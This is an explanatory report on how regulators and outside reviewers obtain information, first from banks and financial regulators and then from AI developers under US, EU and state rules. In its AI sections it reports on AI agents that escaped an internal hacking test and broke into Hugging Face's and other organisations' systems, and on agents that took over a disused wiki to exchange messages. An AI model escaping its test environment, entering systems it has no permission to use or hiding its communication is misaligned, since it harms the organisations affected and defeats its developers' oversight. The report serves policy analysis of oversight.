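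### What compulsion adds to an estimate

The banks in these studies reported their figures as the rules required, often from models that their supervisors had approved, so a subpoena would have produced the same numbers. Penalties for false answers would not have helped much either, because a low estimate from a permitted method is not clearly false. The OFR could punish a bank through the courts for withholding its VaR, but a bank that accurately reported a bad estimate would have complied.

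Officials can avoid part of the problem by asking for holdings instead of risk estimates. With the position data that the OFR has a duty to collect, its staff could apply one method to every bank, so differences in the results would reflect differences in holdings. The figures might still all be wrong, but officials could change an assumption and immediately see how much it affected the results. This takes analysts and computing power as well as legal authority. Where no agreed method exists, as with many tests of AI models, a firm that must report a result may also get to choose how it is measured.

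The OFR does not set capital requirements, so a bank that reports a high risk to it faces no immediate penalty, although the bank's supervisor may get to see the figure. The studies of banks understating their risk all concern figures that help to determine capital, so they don't show whether banks would report more honestly to a body that has no say over capital.

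## Who reviews the regulator

A bank may answer more frankly if the body asking cannot raise its capital requirement. After the 2008 crisis, two American proposals applied similar reasoning to regulators. Each would have created an expert body that could obtain information and publish its assessment of regulators' performance, but could not make or enforce rules. Neither body has been created. Existing reviewers do parts of the same job with narrower powers, and their record gives some idea of how the proposed bodies might have performed.

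### The Sentinel

Levine, who blamed the 2008 crisis largely on regulators who did not act on what they knew, proposed a reviewer called the Sentinel. Its only power would be to demand any information it considered necessary to evaluate financial regulation, from any regulator or financial firm, immediately and without conditions. Its only duty would be to assess the rules and how officials apply them, and to report once a year to the legislature and the executive. It could follow a problem from banks to derivatives to credit ratings, whichever agency was responsible for each.

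Levine's main concern was keeping the Sentinel independent of both politicians and the industry. The President would appoint the senior members, with the Senate's consent, to long, staggered terms, as at the Federal Reserve. They could not take money from the financial industry even after they left, although Levine describes this ban as temporary in one place and permanent in another. The large staff would include economists, lawyers, former supervisors and people with senior experience in the markets. Levine accepted that such people could earn far more elsewhere, so the Sentinel would have to pay market salaries. The OFR's trouble in hiring economists suggests that he was right. The design also needs an independent budget, but in his 2010 paper Levine asks only for adequate resources and doesn't say where they would come from.

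Levine called the Sentinel's power conventional, but his rule on secrecy was unconventional. The Sentinel could demand information even if regulators wanted it kept confidential, and it would eventually publish everything it collected. Suppose it had learned in August 2008 that about $7 billion of Lehman's reported liquidity was unavailable. Publishing the figure immediately would probably have started a run, and a year later it would have been too late to warn anyone. Levine allowed for a delay but did not say how long. The Sentinel could publish its judgments of regulators quickly and data on named firms later, but an alert investor could probably work out which firm a sharp judgment concerned.

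### The Financial System Safety Board

A year before Levine's paper, *Creating a Financial System Safety Board* (Stanton, 2009) made a similar proposal to the Treasury Secretary and the head of the National Economic Council, the White House's economic policy staff. Stanton modeled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can obtain information and recommend changes but cannot compel anyone to adopt them. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its reports in writing within 90 days.

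Stanton wanted the board to cover every kind of financial firm because he believed that risk migrates to the place where government is least equipped to deal with it, a principle he called Stanton's Law. In 1989 he had told a Senate committee that stricter rules for savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, would push mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where capital rules were looser, and the mortgages did move there.

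Stanton did not trust a council of regulators to find such gaps. The Obama administration had proposed a council two months earlier, and he expected its members to avoid subjects that would embarrass their own agencies. His proposed board would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The agencies concerned would have to reply promptly in writing to its reports, and the board could publish data as well as recommendations.

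The comparison with accident investigators only partly fits. An accident investigator has a wreck to examine, and there are enough accidents to check whether a recommendation worked. Financial crises are rare, and Stanton's board would mostly have to warn of them in advance. In November 2008, Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, had suggested a similar agency that would investigate financial failures and draw lessons from them, which is closer to what accident investigators do. Stanton preferred to leave ordinary bank failures to the regulators, because many have nothing to do with the wider system.

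Stanton listed five dangers that his board might have caught, including the heavy borrowing of the big investment banks and the flawed standards of the credit rating agencies. He drew up the list after the crash, when it was easy to tell the important dangers from the rest. In Levine's history, some warnings did reach the public or officials in time. The FBI publicly warned of an epidemic of mortgage fraud in 2004, and hedge funds told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury in 2007 that commercial banks were increasingly fragile. Supporters of a new board therefore have to argue that officials would find it harder to ignore, as well as that it would know more.

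### Whether a body without rules to make is harder to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Lobbying and the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry are familiar causes. Stanton was more concerned with a subtler kind that the economist Willem Buiter called cognitive regulatory capture, in which officials absorb the industry's aims and view of the world "as if by osmosis", without any corruption.

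Stanton and Levine both argue that a body without regulatory power is less exposed to capture. Such a body cannot grant a licence or relax a capital requirement, so a firm gains less by winning it over. It also has fewer past decisions to defend. Levine points out that if a regulator approves a practice and later finds it dangerous, acting against it means admitting a mistake, and the regulator may fear losing credibility with the firm. Agencies may also avoid criticising one another for fear of a fight. Stanton adds that lawmakers can safely give more independence to a body that can only write reports.

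A counterexample in Levine's own paper weakens the first of these arguments. Credit rating agencies had no power to make rules, yet the firms they rated paid them. An influential opinion is worth buying even if it has no legal force, so banks would try to shape the Sentinel's reports unless those reports had no effect on policy.

Levine's pay scale and ban on industry money are sensible defences against ordinary capture, but they do less against cognitive capture, because he considers it critical to hire people who have spent their careers in the markets. A reviewer that gets most of its information from regulators may also come to see things their way. The problem would be more severe for the industry-run regulators some people have proposed for AI.

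The argument about past decisions is stronger, at least at first, because a new reviewer has approved nothing. After ten annual reports, it will have called some practices safe and, like the regulator, may be reluctant to change its mind. Long terms for its members make this worse, but staggered terms help because each new member has no past decisions to defend.

Officials can also ignore a body that only gives advice. Stanton concedes that the Department of Transportation and Congress have resisted many of the NTSB's proposals, though they have adopted or had to address many others. He relies on the duty to reply in writing, which commits an agency to reasons that investigators can compare with what it knew at the time if the danger materialises. Levine relies on prominence instead. He says regulators could dispute the Sentinel's analysis and win, but they would have to argue in public with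 someone who had the same information. His argument is reasonable, but it assumes that legislators want that debate, and Congress has shown little interest in the OFR Director's annual testimony.

The third common objection is that financial regulation already has too many layers. Levine answers that no existing body combines independence, expertise and a view of the whole system, and that the Sentinel would take no powers from anyone. This answer works better for regulators, who would keep their authority, than for firms, which would face one more body with a right to question them. If Levine is right about 2008, a more limited Sentinel would be enough, one that mostly reads regulators' files and questions firms only if those files contain nothing useful.

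### GAO and the two new American bodies

GAO already reviews regulators largely in this way, and the Dodd-Frank Act authorized it to audit the Financial Stability Oversight Council. GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012) examined both the Council and the OFR two years after Congress created them. The auditors acknowledged that the job was inherently hard, because threats develop differently from one crisis to the next and most Council members run independent agencies. Their main complaint was about secrecy. According to the Insurance Journal, GAO found that the Council gave little insight into its closed meetings, even on matters that could not move markets. The auditors also said that both bodies published too little information for their progress to be easily assessed.

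GAO made ten recommendations. Six months later, GAO (2013) told a House subcommittee that, according to the Treasury, the Council and the OFR had considered them, and that officials had described steps they were taking or considering on some. HousingWire reported that Richard Berner, then the OFR's director, credited his office with following GAO's advice and communicating better with the public. A Treasury official said the Council had also put the advice into practice, for example by posting its annual reports. These are the officials' own accounts, and the changes they mention were fairly easy to make.

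GAO repeated its more difficult criticisms of the Council. In 2014 GAO found that the Council might still be uninformed about critical vulnerabilities, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Perilous Path to Financial Stability* (2014). That November, GAO judged the Council's process for designating nonbanks to be systematic and transparent only "in part". In September 2023, six months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, GAO again warned that the Council's authority did not match its mission, partly because the Council's recommendations are not binding. The Council's staff thought that recommendations could deal with most risks. Only Congress can settle that disagreement, by changing the law. The Council could therefore adopt every other GAO recommendation and leave the most important one open, so a count of adopted recommendations would make the audits look more effective than they were.

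GAO has also tried to make reviews more consistent. In January 2021 it published 18 principles for judging the Council and its member agencies, according to RegReport's *GAO publishes framework for evaluating financial stability efforts* (2021). They cover mandate and scope, governance, risk assessment, risk mitigation, evaluation, and data and information. Agencies can use them to review themselves, and outsiders can use them to check whether an agency's self-review was honest. Publishing the principles also makes it harder for a reviewer to change the test after a failure. Reviewers can use them to judge whether an agency has a sound process for spotting risks, but a sound process may still miss a serious risk.

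### Inspectors general

Most US agencies also have an internal inspector general, who audits the agency's work and investigates misconduct. Levine distinguishes the Sentinel from internal auditors, who check whether an agency followed particular rules. Such an auditor could confirm that the Federal Reserve correctly applied its 1996 policy on credit default swaps, but would not normally ask whether the policy was wise.

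Each inspector general also covers only one agency, so none could have combined what the SEC and the New York Fed separately knew about Lehman. The Dodd-Frank Act partly addressed this by creating a council of the financial agencies' inspectors general, which can evaluate the Financial Stability Oversight Council.

Inspectors general have little protection from removal by the President. The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

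### The International Monetary Fund

Some reviews come from abroad. Since 1999 the IMF, often with the World Bank, has assessed national financial systems and graded their supervision against international standards. The reviewers have no career in the national bureaucracy to protect, but they were still badly wrong about some of the countries that suffered most in 2008.

In 2006 the IMF concluded that Ireland's financial system seemed well placed to absorb a fall in house prices. Two years later the Irish government had to guarantee its banks' debts. In August 2008 the IMF reported that Iceland's banks met the minimum requirements and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient. All three big Icelandic banks collapsed that October. The assessors had relied heavily on figures reported by the banks, and a bank can meet every required ratio until its lenders stop lending. Good ratings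 for supervision on paper also did not do much to predict how banks would fare.

The United States had never had a full IMF assessment of its financial system when the crisis began, and its first came out in 2010. Participation was voluntary until September of that year, so a country whose system most needed a review could go without one. The IMF then made regular assessments compulsory for 25 financial centres.

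### Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority

The closest thing to a standing reviewer of regulators is Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA). The Australian Parliament's *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Act 2021* (2021) set it up to assess the "effectiveness and capability" of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. A public inquiry into misconduct in banking had recommended it, as the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 73, 2020–21* (2021) records.

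FRAA has strong but limited powers to obtain information. The two regulators, their members and their staff must answer FRAA's questions and hand over any information or document it reasonably needs. They cannot use legal privilege to withhold material, though the material remains privileged for other purposes. A companion act of the Australian Parliament ensures that officials do not commit an offence by giving FRAA protected APRA information. But FRAA cannot question banks. If the regulators had never collected data on the loans to the fund with five lenders, FRAA could discover that the data was missing, but not that the debt was 40.

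The Act protects FRAA's independence only in part. Nobody may tell FRAA how to conduct an assessment or what to write in a report, and the minister can dismiss members only on listed grounds such as misbehaviour or bankruptcy. But the minister chooses the three part-time members and can order FRAA to leave a topic out of its regular review, and the Treasury department supplies the staff. FRAA must show a draft to the regulator concerned and consider its written comments, and it may not publish a report until the minister has published it or presented it to Parliament. For a regular review, the minister must do so within 20 sitting days. FRAA also may not limit an assessment to a single case, so it could not carry out an inquiry like the one that followed Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

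FRAA's first review, in August 2022, found ASIC "generally effective" and made four recommendations (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2022, *FRAA says ASIC 'generally effective' but highlights need for 'cultural shift'*). Its review of APRA followed in July 2023. *FRAA makes 5 recommendations for APRA* (Dew, 2023) reports that the review judged supervision of pension funds "effective and capable" but found preparations for handling failing firms less developed. APRA had said the same in its own assessment. It may have been candid because it expected an outsider to check, or FRAA may have learned little that APRA had not already told it. The next day, *APRA supports FRAA review recommendations to enhance superannuation supervision and resolution* (Penny, 2023) reported that APRA had committed to the five recommendations.

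The government had already decided to review the regulators less often. The original law required a review of each regulator every two years, but the 2023–24 budget announced a five-year cycle. The Australian Government (2026) argues that less frequent reviews can be more thorough, give the regulators time to carry out earlier recommendations and cost less. Opposition senators wanted the change removed from the bill, but it became law in December 2025. The amended Act also lets FRAA have no members between reviews.

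FRAA now says that it must complete its next assessments by 30 June 2028 and that a new panel will take office before they start. If the next review of ASIC comes out on that date, almost six years will have passed since the first. The government's reasons have some merit, since two years is a short time to change an agency. But a reviewer with no members cannot notice that a regulator has stopped following its advice, and the legal protection against dismissal has no effect while the posts are empty.

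### Access, publication and the duty to reply

| Reviewer | Access to confidential firm data | Right to publish | Regulator's duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Through the agencies it audits | Yes, leaving out confidential details | Must tell Congress in writing what it has done |
| Inspectors general | Through their own agency | Yes, leaving out confidential details | Agency head comments in regular reports to Congress |
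| IMF assessors | What the country provides | With the country's consent | None |
| FRAA | Through the two regulators, including privileged material | After the minister releases the report | None; may comment on the draft |
| Sentinel (proposed) | Directly from firms and regulators | Everything, possibly after a delay | None proposed |
| Financial System Safety Board (proposed) | From firms and regulators | Yes | Prompt written reply |

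FRAA can see more than most outside reviewers, but only the IMF's assessors have less control over when their findings become public. The Sentinel has sweeping rights to see and publish information but cannot make a regulator respond. Stanton's duty to reply would be easy to add. An agency could answer evasively, but even an evasive reply would help Congress decide what to ask next.

The existing reviewers rely mainly on information that officials have already gathered. The two proposed bodies could also question the five banks directly, so they might find a risk that every regulator had missed. But they would then be judging their own monitoring too. In the United States, giving a body the power to compel firms also now makes it harder to protect that body's leaders from dismissal.

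### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Lawmakers who want an independent reviewer can start with the OFR's existing protections, which are separate income, a fixed term and testimony without clearance. Stanton insisted on separate income because, he wrote, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had skillfully used the yearly budget process to pressure their regulators. He also cited two reported cases from the 1990s in which the Treasury softened its published views under pressure from the companies' supporters, and concluded that even a powerful department may not speak freely about powerful firms.

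Fixed terms protect officials only if the President cannot dismiss them early. From 1935, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Humphrey's Executor* allowed Congress to give this protection to the members of many commissions. The Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercised that power by making binding rules, deciding cases against firms in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court.

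The ruling does not change the status of the OFR's Director, who never had protection from dismissal. But it probably prevents Congress from adding that protection, because the OFR can issue regulations and ask a court to enforce its subpoenas.

A body that only reviews regulators may be treated differently. Roberts noted, in a part of the opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. He cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. A Sentinel that read the regulators' files and reported to Congress would have a fair claim to removal protection. That claim would be much weaker if the Sentinel could sue a bank for refusing to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause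 Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A binding demand for a bank's loan records seems to fit that description closely.

The Court did not decide the point, and the dissenting justices were still concerned. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. That board investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations, so it closely resembles Stanton's proposal. A dissent is not binding, but a President who wanted to dismiss an accident investigator would now have a respectable legal argument.

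The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the President had tried to dismiss. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. The Congressional Research Service says that the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal. The National Law Review says that the constitutional question remains open, and Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling a narrow one about Cook's right to argue her case. Ballotpedia reports that the vote was 5–4 and that whether the President can remove Cook will depend partly on the facts. Under any of these readings, a new reviewer could not easily claim the exception, because the Court ties it to the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the first national banks.

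Congress could also protect a reviewer by placing it in the legislative branch, as it did with GAO, whose head the President cannot dismiss. The reviewer would then depend on Congress for funding. It also could not enforce the law against private firms, because the Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress may not give executive work to an official it can remove. A reviewer that works from regulators' files would have little need for that power.

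The Congressional Research Service also suggests procedural rules, such as a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a vote larger than a simple majority. These rules could restrain a regulator that a President had filled with allies. They would work badly for a reviewer, because a President could stop it from publishing by dismissing enough members to deny it a quorum. A law that fixed the date of each report and let any single member publish a dissent would protect the reviewer better.

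## The first uses of information powers on AI developers

The US government began requiring reports from AI developers in January 2024 and stopped a year later. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission sent its first binding requests that August. Most of these rules deal with one developer at a time. Officials use them to check whether a firm obeys the law or to learn about accidents, and few provisions help anyone combine information from several firms.

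### The Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general model that could also do serious harm. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

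Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At full speed, a cluster of that size would pass the main model threshold in under twelve days, so officials could learn from these reports who was able to train a model above that threshold before anyone had done so.

Developers had to answer three groups of questions:

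- how they trained the model and protected the work from theft and tampering
- who owned and held the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which people try to make it do dangerous things, and what the company had done about the results

The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep the country supplied in wartime. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from anyone, by subpoena if necessary, to carry out the Act, including to study whether industry can meet the needs of national defence. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of this size, but the prison term might worry its executives.

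At the end of January 2024 the White House announced that it had used these powers to make developers report. That September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make this reporting a standing requirement. Each quarter, a company would have to say whether it had passed a threshold or planned to do so within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. Opponents argued that Congress had meant section 705 for surveys of military suppliers, not for checks on the safety of commercial products, but no court ruled on this.

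President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting requirement ended too, because the Commerce Department had not adopted its regulation. Congress created the OFR by statute, so abolishing it would take another act of Congress. The Commerce Department never published the developers' answers, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether officials used them.

### What the European Commission can demand

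The EU AI Act is much harder to withdraw. Its duties for companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market have applied since August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the Commission of them, assess and reduce the models' risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. But according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, could engage with companies only informally until 2 August 2026.

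The Commission's main information power is in Article 91 of the Act. It can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must:

1. state its legal basis and purpose
2. specify the information required
3. set a deadline
4. mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

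The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending it a request. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes. EU court rulings on information requests in competition cases suggest that judges will expect the AI Office to state the purpose of its requests more precisely as an inquiry goes on.

This power is narrower than the OFR's because it is tied to compliance, whereas the OFR can demand information from a sound bank that has broken no rule. Article 91 also includes a broader route through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the experts need for their own tasks, which include warning of systemic risks, if the request is necessary and proportionate. This is the closest the Act comes to a monitoring power, but the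 experts have to persuade the Commission to use it.

Article 92, as Better Regulation reproduces it, lets the Commission evaluate a model if the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after the panel has raised an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A European Commission regulation sets out the procedure. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft also listed the model's weights and the computers that host it. Few financial supervisors have comparable powers. A bank examiner can read a risk model's output, but an AI evaluator with this access could run the model on tasks its developer never tried.

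According to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

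### The first requests

The European Commission calls informal compliance talks the AI Office's "first tool of choice". It held such talks with developers for a year before sending its first formal requests in the week of 24 August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. A law firm's article on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv and another news outlet had reported them on 26 August.

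The European Commission sent two sets of requests. The first required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The second concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them.

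Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety requests to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. This spares cooperative firms some paperwork. But the Commission now holds formal answers from some developers and informal ones from others, and only misleading formal answers can lead to a fine. If officials later wanted to compare security across the industry, they would probably have to ask again.

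Euractiv also reports that a firm that does not reply would get another request before facing a fine. The Act does not require this extra step, but a warning would probably make a fine easier to defend in court.

On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss them. Officials then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and Virkkunen described another round in early November.

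In December Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. The Commission had not yet announced a fine or a finding that anyone had broken the Act. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the August requests, which is encouraging, but the Commission has not published the answers. The two companies that received the detailed questions have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so they were among the most likely to cooperate. Four months of requests provide very little evidence of how a developer would respond if a truthful answer could shut it out of the European market.

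The AI Office also needs enough staff to read the information it receives. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The OFR was slow to collect data even though it had more staff.

### What the authorities knew about the 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it. The models had been taking an internal hacking test that began on 9 July, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* recounts, and had found a way out to the internet.

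Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was responsible, and the developer had the records that would identify the attacker. An authority that heard from Hugging Face could have asked the few companies that run such tests whether any agent had left its test environment that week. The AI Office could not compel an answer until 2 August. Even with that power, it would have needed someone to send it the report that Hugging Face made to the police.

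Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Before this review, a binding request for information about known incidents would have produced an honest but wrong answer. A requirement to search the records and report the result would have been more useful.

In early November Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies did report incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen added that other companies had also had incidents, and that firms sometimes did not know what their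 own agents were doing.

As with the fund that had five lenders, each report may be accurate without revealing the total. The Commission asked two companies for a count of incidents, but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. To get a total, the Commission would have to ask all of them the same question, with the same definition of an incident and the same start date.

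Reports may also arrive late. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the incident happened in the spring, and Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

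It is unclear whether the incident-reporting duty applied to the Hugging Face incident. The think tank cep points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty covers only models already on it. The model involved was unreleased. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a developer could make a respectable argument against it from the text, and no court has ruled. A clear rule would start the reporting period when a model reaches a system that its developer has no permission to use, whether or not the model is on the market.

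### Reporting to American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

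Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks, and send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They cover uses that customers never see, but each company chooses its own methods, so officials would find the summaries hard to compare.

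The Office of Emergency Services must keep the incident reports out of public records and publish an anonymised summary each year. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not expressly allow the office to ask follow-up questions, which officials neglected to do at Lehman.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models' conduct met the criteria for deception.

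New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Developers must also register with the office, state who owns them and help to pay its costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

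Registration gives the regulator a list of covered firms, so it can notice when one of them stops reporting. The chosen department's staff already examine banks, so the state won't have to build an inspection culture from nothing, though the department will need staff who understand AI models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and appoint a board committee to receive the results.

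None of the four commitments involves sending information to the government. The auditors report to the company's own board, which can act on what it learns but cannot see what is happening at other companies. The accord also sets no penalty for breaking the commitments, but its signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to write these steps into law.

Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to put minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The dates make it possible to identify a late company, but outsiders will have to rely on the companies or the White House for that information.

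The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that the President formed in October, wants more than the accord requires. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One leader, Emil Michael, is to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October.

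Even without such a law, the government can put pressure on AI developers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recalls that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. A company may well answer voluntary questions from a government that can do this. But officials used export powers to settle a safety question, and no statute specified what evidence would end the dispute.

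### Who could compel what under the federal bills

Three proposals before Congress would give federal officials a firmer basis for compelling information from AI developers. They differ mainly in who would be told about a danger and who could stop a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a company to slow or shut down its system, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two members of the House introduced it two days after OpenAI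 admitted the Hugging Face breach. The bill would not cover that breach, because it excludes both incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this power would cover models that nobody outside the company has used. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from adding their own rules on incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has been reworking it to expand incident reporting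 and override only weaker state laws.

Anthropic's draft bill relies more on outsiders. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This is the draft's most useful idea for a monitoring body, because the warning would not have to go through the developer. An evaluator that worked for several developers might also notice a fault they shared. An evaluator's independence would depend on who chose and paid it.

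The draft gives officials much less power to act on a warning. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk. That risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A company has an interest in a strict standard, but judicial review also protects against improvised orders like the one Anthropic had faced.

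### The regimes compared

| | Who is covered | What officials receive or can demand | Penalty | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2024–25 (revoked) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of large clusters | Training plans, security, test results | $10,000 fine or a year in prison for wilful refusal | Protected, unless the President found that secrecy harmed national defence |
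| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Information needed to check compliance; access to the model; incident reports for the most advanced models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary |
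| New York (from 2027) | Large developers | Registration; incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developers may redact what they publish |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Nothing; auditors report to company boards | None | Findings stay in the company |

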